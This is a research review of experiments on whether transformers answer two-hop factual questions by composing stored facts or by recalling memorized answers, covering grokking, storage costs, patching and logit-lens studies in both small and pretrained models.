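Wang and colleagues explain the transition by circuit efficiency, with the number of stored facts as a rough measure of what each circuit costs. Let A be the number of familiar atomic facts. (The reserved facts add the same amount to both sides, so they can be left out.)

A network that memorizes has to store the A atomic facts and the φA two-hop answers in its training set, for a total of A(1 + φ) items.

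A network that answers by chaining two facts stores all A atomic facts in its lower layers. It can't go back to those layers once it has found the bridge entity, so its upper layers need a second copy of every fact that training uses as a second hop. Counting both copies, the network stores at most 2A facts. Such networks fail when the second hop is a fact that training never used in that position, because the upper layers have no copy of it.

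With A = 38,000, the numbers are as follows:

| φ | Facts stored by memorizing | Facts stored by composing, at most | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76,000 | 76,000 | 1.0 |
| 7.2 | 311,600 | 76,000 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 380,000 | 76,000 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 |

The two totals are equal at φ = 1 only if composing requires its upper limit of 2A stored facts. If φ = 1 and the training questions are selected at random, only about 63% of the facts appear as a second hop, so composing requires storing about 62,000 facts rather than 76,000. On this count, composing never requires more storage than memorizing, because each training question adds one stored answer to the memorizing network and at most one copied fact to the composing one. Any real break-even point must therefore come from costs that the count leaves out.

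The compositional route needs attention heads that move the bridge entity to the last token, and vectors for that entity that match across contexts. Wang and colleagues expect such components to matter little when there are many facts. The count assumes that every fact takes the same amount of weight, whether it links two or three tokens to an answer, and whichever layer stores it. Nobody has directly measured how efficient the two routes are in this network.

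Still, the count fits the order of learning that Du and colleagues observed. Their 400 first-hop facts and 400 second-hop facts did not overlap, so a network that composed them would not need to store any fact twice. It would store 800 facts, while a network that memorized would store those 800 plus 6,400 two-hop answers, or nine times as many. That is close to the ratio at φ = 18, where Wang's network also learned to chain facts without a long delay. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this could be a coincidence.

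### An independent check, and an exception

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested the idea of double storage without looking inside the network in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. Earlier research had found that a transformer can store up to about 2 bits of factual information per weight. If so, researchers can estimate how a network stores facts by measuring how many it can learn at a given size.

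Researchers trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million weights, on questions about fictional people. They then compared three possibilities: the network stores each fact once, stores each fact twice, or separately stores the answer to every two-hop question, which requires chaining two facts. The results fitted double storage best. When the networks could write out the intermediate answer and read it back as input, the results fitted single storage. The evidence is only approximate, since the researchers' own measurement for single facts was about 1.6 bits per weight, and the two-hop results curved away from the predicted line.

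The same study found that some very small networks memorized the two-hop answers and never generalized, even though composing would have taken less storage. In this experiment, each person had only four relations to other people, so storing all the two-hop answers separately took roughly twice as much information as storing each fact twice, as composing requires.

Johnston and colleagues suggest that these networks got stuck storing two-hop answers, even though composing atomic facts would have taken less capacity. The training set contained ten two-hop questions for every atomic one, so learning a two-hop answer lowered the total loss more than learning an atomic fact did, and the networks filled their limited capacity with two-hop answers. To learn the atomic facts they needed for composing, they would have had to give up some of those answers first. That would have raised the loss, so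 training had no gradual way to reach the solution that used less capacity.

### Stronger weight decay speeds up the change

If the compositional route replaces the direct one because it needs smaller weights, then stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, should make the change happen sooner. Wang and colleagues report in an appendix that, at φ = 9, stronger weight decay did make the network generalize in fewer steps, and weaker weight decay delayed generalization.

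This supports the explanation by efficiency, but as with modular addition, high accuracy on unseen questions doesn't show that the stored answers are gone.

### Is the direct route gone after grokking?

Wang and colleagues describe grokking as a transition from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. Their patching experiments show that the generalizing circuit becomes stronger, but this doesn't mean the memorizing circuit disappears.

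Replacing the vector at the first relation makes the compositional route support a different answer. If the top answer changes, the compositional route has outweighed whatever supports the old one. Suppose that, after the edit, the compositional route adds 9 to the logit of the new answer, a remnant of the direct route adds 2 to the logit of the old answer, and all other logits are 0. The top answer changes, just as it would without the remnant, so the causal strength is the same in both cases.

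After grokking, changing the entity or the first relation no longer affected the layer-5 vector at the last token. A direct route through the lower layers would have to carry information about both to that token, so little of that route seems to remain. But in this test, a vector counts as changed only if its top word under the logit lens changes. The top word there is the second relation, and a weaker trace of a stored answer could still be present without changing it.

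A stored answer might also depend on the vector the researchers replaced. The vector at the "state" token could still contain information about Dallas, and the upper layers could use "Dallas, state" to look up Austin. Replacing the vector would then change the answer even if the network never used Texas.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with vectors from other facts rules this out as the whole explanation, since a vector for Texas that comes from Houston contains no such key. They also replaced the vector at the last token with one from a question that had a different answer, so that no trace of the original answer could help. This replacement makes the experiment a good test of whether the network can compose, but also removes the contribution that someone looking for a remnant would want to measure.

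In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the first relation in three neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in the lower layers had almost no effect on two-hop accuracy, but doing it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Blocking layers 6 to 8 left the lower layers intact, so accuracy should have stayed high if a direct route there could still produce answers on its own. This is the best evidence that the direct route had lost most of its strength, though it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution to the logits. They also report a single accuracy for two-hop questions, without separating those in the training set from unseen ones.

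A more decisive test would need that separation. One could take two-hop questions from the training set, replace the bridge entity's vector with another entity's, and record the logit of the original answer, then do the same with unseen questions. An imperfect edit might leave some of the original bridge entity behind, but that should raise the original answer's logit equally in both groups. If the logit stayed higher for training questions, the network would still contain stored answers, and both routes would be contributing to the output on the same question.

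The networks that Johnston and colleagues trained may contain such a remnant. Even those that composed facts had a lower loss on training questions than on unseen ones, and in most cases the gap grew with network size. The researchers suggest that the networks may have used part of their capacity to memorize two-hop answers, though they consider the evidence weak.

### Do networks compose before they grok?

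In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Wang's conclusion. They report that networks follow identical paths on familiar facts before and after grokking. On their account, the network learns during grokking to use more of its memorized facts in a path that already exists, rather than acquiring a new way of reasoning.

They used the same kind of invented facts, with the same numbers of entities and relations, but the two studies differ in ways that matter here:

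| | Wang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | separate for each layer | shared between layers |
| φ when examining the circuit | 9 | 18 |
| Questions on which accuracy rises late | unseen combinations of familiar facts | combinations of reserved facts |
| Evidence for the route | patching and logit lens | logit lens |

The third row may account for most of the disagreement. In He's main experiment, the network fitted its training questions after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the bridge entity began to appear consistently in the logit lens for questions about reserved facts, and accuracy on those questions rose until it leveled off after about a million steps. He and colleagues call this late rise grokking. The network could probably combine familiar facts long before then, because at φ = 18 even Wang's ordinary network could do so before it had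 fitted its training questions. A network "before grokking" in He's sense may therefore correspond to one after grokking in Wang's, and both teams could be right about the networks they examined.

Sharing weights also makes the compositional route easier to learn. If the later layers use the same weights as the earlier ones, a network that has learned "Texas, capital" as an atomic fact can apply it when Texas is the bridge entity, provided the vector for Texas has a suitable form. The upper layers in Wang's model had to learn the second hop separately, which they did slowly. Without second copies of the facts, composing at φ = 18 requires storing 38,000 facts, compared with 722,000 for memorizing, which doubles the advantage in the table above. With shared weights, the direct route may never have dominated for long.

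He and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks with shared weights and suggest that ordinary transformers can't learn to chain reserved facts. That suggestion now looks too strong, since Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary transformer to chain them by changing the format of the atomic facts.

The difference in measurement is harder to dismiss. He and colleagues count a network as composing if the logit lens finds the correct bridge entity in its intermediate layers. Wang's network would have passed that test at the start of grokking, when patching showed that the bridge entity had little influence on the answer. Johnston and colleagues found a similar problem with linear probes, which detected the bridge entity no more easily in networks that composed than in networks that memorized. So the same reading before and after grokking doesn't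 establish that the network used the same route both times.

The logit lens did pick up one real difference between He's networks. When the researchers added training questions that used the reserved facts only as second hops, accuracy on combinations of reserved facts again rose late, but the lens did not find the bridge entity. These networks were about as accurate on the original test as networks in which the lens did find it, but they could not later combine newly learned facts with old ones. The other networks often could when the new fact came first, though not when it came second.

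*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) reports patching results for a related design, in which networks read from the same memory on every pass through a loop. Each fact had one main storage site, which the network used both for atomic questions and for the second hop. Substituting another bridge entity changed the two-hop answer in 92% to 99.5% of cases. This is good evidence that networks with shared memory can really compose facts, but not that they do so from the start of training.

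One could test He's claim where it conflicts with Wang's by training networks with and without shared weights at φ = 7.2, saving copies before either network generalizes to unseen combinations of familiar facts, and patching in a different bridge entity in those copies. If the answers of the network with shared weights already followed the inserted entity, it would be composing also before it grokked in Wang's sense.

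## What happens to combinations of facts that are rare in training?

A two-hop question may be missing from the training set even though both of its facts appear there in many other combinations. Wang's networks eventually answered nearly all such questions. Questions are harder when their second hop uses a fact that never filled that role in training. A standard transformer can learn to state such a fact on its own and still be unable to use it in a chain.

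When a network is asked about a rare combination of facts, there are three possible outcomes. It may fail to answer. It may answer only because it stored that combination during training, in which case it will fail on similar combinations it hasn't seen. Or it may have stored the answer and also be able to work it out by combining the separate facts. A correct answer doesn't show which of the last two occurred, so one has to know what the training text contained.

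### Which facts can serve as the second hop?

Zhang and colleagues sorted unseen questions by whether each fact was familiar (used in two-hop training questions) or reserved (seen only as an atomic fact). They trained a standard eight-layer transformer for 3.5 million steps at φ = 7.2, with these results:

| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | familiar | nearly perfect after a long delay |
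| reserved | familiar | over 80%, later still |
| familiar | reserved | near chance throughout |
| reserved | reserved | near chance throughout |

The network can answer the Dallas question even if "Dallas, state" appeared in training only as an atomic fact. If "Texas, capital" appeared only as an atomic fact, the network completes that fact correctly but can't use it to get from Dallas to Austin.

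Ye and colleagues found the same order of learning. Their network first memorized its training questions, then generalized to unseen combinations of familiar facts, and finally generalized to questions that begin with a reserved fact.

Zhang and colleagues swapped vectors for the same bridge entity in their patching experiment, and the results help explain the last phase. Vectors from reserved facts became interchangeable later than those from familiar facts, and accuracy on questions that begin with a reserved fact rose at the same time. Once a reserved fact leads to the usual vector for Texas, the upper layers can use it without learning anything new.

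This apparently happens only when a minority of the facts are reserved. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, a network reached the third phase when 20% of the atomic facts were reserved, but not when 50% or 70% were.

Training on atomic facts doesn't help the second hop in the same way. When the network answers "Texas, capital", its lower layers find Austin, and the upper layers only have to turn that vector into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that, for atomic facts, a single linear map could predict the last token's final state almost perfectly from its vector at layer 5, but the fit was much worse for two-hop questions. Blocking the last token from attending to the entity in the lower layers badly damaged recall of atomic facts, while blocking it in layers 6 to 8 made little difference. The upper layers therefore learn to combine Texas with "capital" from two-hop questions that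 end in that fact, not from practice on the fact alone.

Ye and colleagues tested this for individual facts. They removed certain facts from the second-hop position in all training questions but kept them as atomic facts and as first hops. The network then failed on unseen questions that needed those facts as second hops and did as well as before on the others. Training on atomic facts was not necessary for familiar combinations, since a network that saw only two-hop questions still generalized to unseen ones, though much later.

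Because φ is an average, it can hide facts that don't meet this requirement. If the training questions are selected at random, about e^(−φ) of the facts never serve as a second hop. At φ = 7.2, that is less than 0.1%, or about 28 of the 38,000 familiar facts. At φ = 0.5, it is 61%, and the model would not store those facts where they are needed for the second hop, however long it trained on the same questions.

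### Testing whether the network stores facts twice

Johnston and colleagues, whose capacity measurements suggested that a network stores each fact once for each hop, also tested how their networks generalized. They kept every fact in training as an atomic question but removed some two-hop questions. In six tests, they removed all two-hop questions with a particular first person, first relation, bridge person, final attribute, pair of first person and relation, or pair of bridge person and attribute. In a seventh, they removed only particular complete questions. The networks generalized only in the seventh test, where every part of the missing questions still appeared in its usual position in other questions. When networks wrote out the bridge person before answering, they could always use facts that training had never used as second hops, as one would expect if one copy of each fact is then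 enough.

The networks of Johnston and colleagues also failed when a fact was missing only as a first hop, which conflicts with the table above. They were much smaller, which may fully explain the conflict, but the wording of the questions may also have contributed. In the symbolic experiments, "Dallas, state" is both a complete question and the beginning of a longer one, so the network has to produce Texas at the same token in both. In the English questions, the answer comes after a question mark, so atomic training doesn't require Texas to be available before that point. If the wording is the reason, the success with reserved first hops may not carry over to ordinary text.

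Frequent combinations can also cause problems, as they did in the very small networks that got stuck storing two-hop answers. In their training data, which had four relations per person, each two-hop question appeared 2.5 times as often as each atomic one. In the main experiment, which had 17 relations per person, the ratio was only about 0.6.

The trapped networks did little better than guessing on atomic questions and failed on every held-out set, so they were recalling answers without composing facts. Frequency may not be the only cause, because composing also saves much less storage with four relations than with 17.

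### Does exposure to combinations teach composition?

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied the same question in natural language. They invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. They divided the people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friend and enemy came from their own group. The training text contained biographies of everyone, but only one group, the exposed people, also appeared in text about combinations of facts.

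The researchers trained transformers with 124 million weights from scratch on this text. They then fine-tuned the networks (trained them further) on questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed people.

Without the additional text, a network could answer 97% of single-fact questions but about 1% of two-hop questions. The researchers tried nine kinds of additional text, written as ordinary sentences, structured records or both. Some named the bridge person, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and others left the name out.

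| Additional text | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| records of single facts | 1% | 1% |
| sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| records that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| sentences without the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| records without the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| sentences with and without the bridge | 68% | 1% |
| records with and without the bridge | 69% | 1% |
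| sentences and records, each with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% |
| all formats | 71% | 1% |

Facts about unexposed people never appeared in combinations, so nothing in training led the upper layers to store them, and fine-tuning on other people's combinations didn't help. A second network design showed the same pattern. Accuracy on three-hop questions was 1% to 2% for both groups in every condition.

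The 76% for exposed people is much harder to interpret. Karmim and colleagues kept the test questions out of fine-tuning but didn't exclude their answers from the earlier training text. A sentence such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" contains the answer to a two-hop question about Marcus. They don't state that the text covered every combination, but it was long enough to do so. The sentences without the bridge added about 70 million distinct tokens for 800,000 possible two-hop facts, or about 87 per fact, and a sentence like the one about Marcus takes about a dozen.

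Two other figures point toward recall. The exposed people had 400,000 atomic facts, so φ was at most 2. Combinations made up 70% of the training mixture, which Karmim and colleagues describe as favorable to composition, but repeating the same combinations doesn't raise φ. The best-performing network also answered 76% of two-hop questions correctly overall but only 60% when it had both single facts right, whereas a network that composes should do better when it has both facts.

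That comparison is shaky because the published accuracies are inconsistent. The same network scored 99% on single-fact questions overall, but only 60% when asked to name a friend or an enemy. Even if the network recalls answers, it may also do some composition, since each exposed person's facts served as second hops about twice on average, assuming the text covered every combination. One could test this by omitting some combinations about exposed people from all training text while keeping those people's facts in other combinations. The experiment shows that exposure is necessary for answering these questions, but not that it teaches composition.

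Both explanations fit the finding that training on text that names the bridge person doesn't help. Once "Delia Crane" appears in the sentence, the network can predict Ashford from her name alone, so it gets no practice at linking Marcus directly to Ashford or at identifying Delia internally and then applying a second fact about her.

### Raising φ in real text

Factual text tends to contain few combinations to learn from. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, put the ratio φ at about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia. They take 3.6 as the lowest ratio at which Wang's networks generalized, while Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at about 5.4.

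Adding more questions can't always close the gap. If each entity has b atomic facts on average and the facts link entities at random, each fact can be followed by about b others. Abramov and colleagues show that φ, the ratio of inferred to atomic facts, therefore can't go much above b for two-hop questions in a large collection. The limit also applies to each relation separately, so rare relations may fall short even when the overall average is high enough.

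They used a language model to invent additional facts and questions, some of them false, and trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on the expanded data. For questions that compare two entities, they went from 120 atomic facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, or 8 questions per fact. For questions that chain facts, they went from 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, or 6.25 questions per fact.

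| Questions built from facts that training never used in multi-step questions | Original data | Expanded data |
|---|---|---|
| comparing two entities | 59% | 96% |
| chaining facts | 3% | 7% |

The success was therefore almost entirely on comparison questions, such as whether two museums are in the same country. A network can look up both countries in the same layers and then compare them, so it doesn't need a second copy of either fact. The expansion barely helped with chaining, which does need a second copy. Guessing yes or no would also get about half of the comparisons right.

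The expanded network scored 93% on the other chaining questions, but it isn't clear how much of that came from composing facts. Abramov and colleagues define these questions in one place as unseen combinations of familiar facts and in another as combinations included in training. They also attribute the score to memorization. The network learned more slowly and generalized less, even on comparisons, when full Wikipedia paragraphs replaced the short statements of facts.

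Zhang and colleagues raised φ by selecting real facts instead of inventing new ones. From Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts, they took the 100 best-connected people, everything directly linked to them, and all the facts among these entities. This made φ = 7.2 possible only by excluding most poorly connected entities, whose combinations are the rare ones.

### Remedies: looping and the identity bridge

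If the second hop fails because the upper layers lack the fact, supplying it there should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by further training only layers 6 to 8 of a trained network on the reserved facts. They presented each fact as a pair of internal vectors, one for the entity and one for the relation, and used no two-hop questions about those facts. Accuracy on questions with a reserved second hop rose substantially, which is good evidence that they had failed because the upper layers had no copy of the fact.

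Their other remedy was a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice. Like He's networks with shared weights, it doesn't need a second copy of each fact, provided the vector for the bridge entity resembles the one the network forms when it reads that entity as input. The cosine similarity between these two vectors, where 1 means they point the same way, was 0.81 in the looped network and about 0 in a standard one.

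| Data for the looped network | Reserved second fact only | Both facts reserved |
|---|---|---|
| invented facts | 97% | 84% |
| Wikidata facts | 79% | 66% |

Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues report a score of about 60% on invented questions with two reserved facts, probably for a shallower network. Deeper looped networks did better, while one with four layers reached only about 10%.

Changing the training data can also help, but not necessarily by teaching composition. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that networks trained on atomic facts without any two-hop questions couldn't chain the facts. The researchers then added an "identity bridge", a set of examples in which each bridge entity is both the question and the answer, such as "Texas" followed by "Texas". With this addition, the networks answered nearly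 all two-hop questions when there was only one kind of first-hop relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine.

To find out why this works, Lin and colleagues analyzed a simplified network in which each input token adds a fixed set of scores to the logits:

1. The identity example gives "Texas" a high score for the answer Texas, and the fact "Texas, capital" gives it a high score for Austin.
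2. The fact "Dallas, state" requires "Dallas" to have a high score for Texas as well.
3. Training favors solutions that reuse the same pattern of scores, so "Dallas" takes on the pattern of "Texas", including its high score for Austin.
4. In the question "Dallas, state, capital", the last token raises the scores of all capitals, and the scores from "Dallas" make Austin the highest.

This route is direct because the network adds the score for Austin without first computing Texas. But the network didn't store the link between Dallas and Austin from any training question. So a correct answer to an unseen combination doesn't prove that the network composed the facts.

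The same mechanism probably explains the decline with more relations, because "Dallas" would have high scores for several answers and fixed scores can't indicate which answer belongs to which relation. Full transformers showed a similar pattern of logits and a similar decline, which suggests they also relied on this shortcut.

### Did any network use both routes?

Failure is by far the best documented outcome for facts that training never used as second hops. Recall without composition also occurs, including in networks that were not trapped. At step 3,000, Zhang and colleagues could read the final answer from their network with the logit lens, but the bridge entity was still unclear. The network was apparently recalling its two-hop answers before it could compose them.

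An experiment by Ye and colleagues comes closest to showing both routes in one network. They took a copy saved partway through generalization and grouped unseen questions by how often training had used their second fact as a second hop. Accuracy was higher for facts that training had used more often. (The text and the figure caption disagree on whether the first fact was familiar or reserved, but the second was familiar in either case.)

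By then, the network had long since fitted its training questions, including those whose second fact it couldn't yet use reliably in new combinations. It was probably still answering many of the latter from memory while it composed answers that involved more common facts. If so, the two circuits coexisted by handling different questions. That isn't enough to support the hypothesis about rare combinations in large language models, which is that both routes are active on the same question.

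None of these experiments tested that directly. One could train a network on data where some combinations appear once and others hundreds of times, while all the atomic facts appear equally often as second hops, and then replace the bridge entity's vector to look for leftover stored answers. If undertraining preserves such answers, the original answer should keep a larger share of its logit after the replacement for rare combinations that the network still learned than for common ones.

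## Do pretrained language models use both routes?

Replacing the bridge entity's vector is also the best way to look for both routes in a pretrained language model. Researchers usually don't know which combinations of facts appeared in the model's training text, so they have to infer the routes from its answers and internal states. The simplest experiments are misleading when either route alone can produce the right answer.

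### Why removing a route can mislead

Suppose three models all give Austin a logit of 7 on the Dallas question and Houston a logit of 2. The first model gets all 7 from the compositional route, the second gets all 7 from the direct route, and the third gets 4 from the compositional route and 3 from the direct route. A researcher removes Texas from each model's internal state or replaces it with California. The table shows the resulting logits, with the top answer in bold.

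| Routes in the model | Texas removed | Texas replaced with California |
|---|---|---|
| compositional only | Austin 0, **Houston 2** | Austin 0, Houston 2, **Sacramento 7** |
| direct only | **Austin 7**, Houston 2 | **Austin 7**, Houston 2, Sacramento 0 |
| both | **Austin 3**, Houston 2 | Austin 3, Houston 2, **Sacramento 4** |

If the researcher records only the top answer, removing Texas makes the model with both routes look as if it had only the direct one. Replacing Texas makes the same model look purely compositional, because its answer changes to Sacramento. The logits after the replacement distinguish all three models, since the two routes now support different answers.

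Removal can also exaggerate a component's role. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capitals with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions changed almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, which showed no sign of carrying information about any particular capital.

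Yavuz then tested two-hop chains, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the question about the main character usually made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Often, part of the group was enough. In 3 of 10 chains for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each reverse the model's preference.

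This kind of redundancy doesn't show that there are two routes, because both sets of neurons could belong to the same one. The edit also pushed the model toward the bridge entity itself, not toward the answer that a different bridge entity would give. Values copied from an unrelated chain substantially lowered the correct answer's lead too, so part of the effect was just disruption.

### Does one route dominate each example?

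Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for signs of the compositional route in 18 kinds of two-step task. In some, the model had to translate a word's antonym, give the birth year of a book's author, or name the capital of a landmark's country. A few were arithmetic, such as adding 100 and doubling. Each prompt gave ten solved examples followed by a new input, and left out the intermediate step to avoid pushing the model toward the compositional route.

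They analyzed only questions for which Llama 3 (3B) correctly answered both the whole question and each step on its own. Twelve of the tasks had enough of these questions to study. They used the logit lens to find the rank of the intermediate answer at every layer. They then scored each example by the best rank the intermediate answer reached, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth.

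When the model translated the antonym of a word into Spanish, the logit lens clearly showed the antonym before the translation. For "bogus", one would expect "authentic" to become prominent in the middle layers, followed by "auténtico". When the model was asked for the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to how visible the intermediate step was (r² = 0.22), so the model could often answer correctly without a visible one.

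The best predictor they found for the traces was how well one fixed shift carries the input's vector to the answer's (r² = 0.65). The relation also held in four other models. But a correlation across a dozen tasks doesn't show that the model computes its answers by applying the shift. The fit of a shift for the second step alone predicted the traces nearly as well (r² = 0.51).

Across all examples, 82% scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, which suggests that one route usually dominates. If the model typically ran both at moderate strength, one might expect many more scores in between.

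However, the scoring scale produces some of this split. An intermediate answer gets a middling score only if its best rank is between third and tenth, out of a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Any lower rank counts as nearly absent. The score also measures only one of the routes, so in an example with a clear intermediate answer, a direct route could supply half of the final logit without changing the score.

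A low score doesn't prove that the model skipped the intermediate step, either, because the logit lens can miss it. The researchers tried a second method, which inserts the vector into a prompt full of repeated words and checks which word the model repeats next. The results were broadly similar, but the correlation with the geometric shift fell to 0.30.

A high score doesn't prove that the model used the intermediate answer, either. Khandelwal and Pavlick also found clear traces of that answer on questions the model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies of language models in which later layers often failed to use a bridge entity that the model had correctly retrieved.

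To test whether the model uses the compositional route, Khandelwal and Pavlick took a vector from a run in which the model was translating the antonym of one word into German, and inserted it into a run in which the model was translating the antonym of a different word into Spanish. The original Spanish answer dropped sharply. The Spanish translation of the inserted antonym rose, as expected if the model uses that route, but only by about a fifth as much. The German translation rose slightly more, so the vector must also have carried either that answer or information about the target language. The effects were smaller on questions about companies and their products, so the evidence for composition is strongest for a task that involves no facts about the world.

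The researchers fitted each shift on 100 examples and measured its accuracy on the others. Where a shift fits well, it therefore describes a regularity that many inputs share, and a direct route that used it could generalize. But they chose well-known films, books and people, and the model may have seen many of the pairs during training, so their results provide little evidence about rare combinations. The researchers suggest that models may use the compositional route for inputs that weren't represented well enough in training for the model to answer directly. This would make the route more important for rare combinations, but they didn't test that idea.

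### Both routes on the Dallas question

Lindsey and colleagues traced in much more detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the sentence about Dallas. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influence which others on one input. Individual neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons with 30 million features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They kept the original model's attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the substitute failed to reproduce. Then they discarded features with little influence on the answer and grouped the rest by hand.

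In the graph, the features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In parallel, the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features lead to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues also report a shortcut on the same input, so some of the support for Austin didn't depend on this chain.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it by editing Claude itself. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The earlier swap of Texas for California was another of these edits.

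These edits are stronger evidence for the compositional route than for the shortcut. Both routes start from Dallas, so suppressing Dallas weakens both. After the swap, Austin's remaining logit wouldn't isolate the shortcut's effect either, because pushing the Texas features below zero does more than remove them and could itself lower Austin's logit.

One could isolate the shortcut by replacing Dallas with Oakland while holding the Texas features at their original values. Any drop in the logit for Austin would then come from routes that bypass those features.

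The Dallas result also can't show how common the combination is. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as examples of what can happen. Still, the result is compatible with the split Khandelwal and Pavlick found, because their score would probably place the Dallas question at the compositional end if the logit lens could detect Texas, whether or not the model also used a shortcut.

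### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

If a model works through a chain of facts strictly in order, each bridge entity should appear in its internal states before the next one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on two open models, GPT-J (6 billion weights) and the stronger Llama 3 (8 billion), using MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain up to four facts. To read an internal state, they inserted its vector into a prompt made of short descriptions of entities and checked which entity the model described next.

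The table gives the average layer at which two entities first became readable, for questions the model answered correctly. The first bridge entity was read at the token for the question's subject, and the final answer was read at the last token.

| Facts in the chain | Llama 3: first bridge entity | Llama 3: final answer | GPT-J: first bridge entity | GPT-J: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
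| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the final answer in both models, as expected if the models use the compositional route. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer became readable before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues report that such reversals were more common in longer chains, although GPT-J's averages don't show one at four hops, where it answered only 42 questions correctly.

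If the final answer can be read early, the model may have used a direct route, or it may have guessed from the form of the question. A question that ends by asking for a continent has few possible answers, and the model may favor a common one before it has processed the rest.

The researchers' second experiment partly addresses this. They ran each question normally and again with random noise added to the subject's vector at the input. Then they inserted single states from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how much the correct answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer states at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than replacing states at the subject, and the difference grew with the length of the chain. In Llama 3, replacing states at the last few tokens had much less effect than replacing them at the subject.

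Since the two runs differed only in the subject, the early states in GPT-J must have contained information about it, so guessing from the form of the question can't be the whole explanation. That information could have been the final answer, as on a direct route, or the subject's identity being passed to later layers. Liu and colleagues favor direct recall, which they argue influences the answer more in weaker models and on longer questions, where composing is less reliable. Their argument is plausible, but comparing two models that differ in many other ways can't establish a trend, and the researchers call their interpretation of these early signals a hypothesis.

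### How often do models chain facts from memory?

Questions about invented facts offer a cleaner test, because a model can't have stored their answers during pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. No training text combined the invented facts with the real ones, so the successes are good evidence that pretrained models can compose facts internally.

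Tests that use real facts can't be controlled as strictly, but they can exclude the most obvious shortcuts. For *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of facts from Wikidata and removed any in which two non-adjacent entities were directly linked in the database. They also removed chains in which an earlier entity's name contained a later entity's name. They counted a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it.

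With step-by-step reasoning turned off, large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly. On chains of four or more facts, none exceeded 12%. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 other chains mixed in as distractors, the same models answered every two-hop question correctly. So they could follow a two-step chain but often failed when they had to recall the facts.

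Yavuz's 2026 neuron study and Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) also measured how well unedited models chain real facts. Shi used questions from MQuAKE.

| Study | Models | Questions | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz | three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights | 20 well-known chains | 55–60% |
| Shi | three models with 7 to 8 billion weights | MQuAKE | 51–54% |
| Detkov and colleagues | DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | Wikidata chains with obvious shortcuts removed | 37–64% |

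The smallest models appeared to do about as well as some of the largest, probably because their questions were easier to answer directly, without the intermediate step. One of the 20 chains goes from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and a model hardly needs France to associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris.

The same problem probably affects MQuAKE. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions when it knew each of the facts involved. Its four-hop score is over three times the best in the Wikidata test, although some of the models tested there are far larger. The two tests use different questions and prompts, but shortcuts could explain much of the gap.

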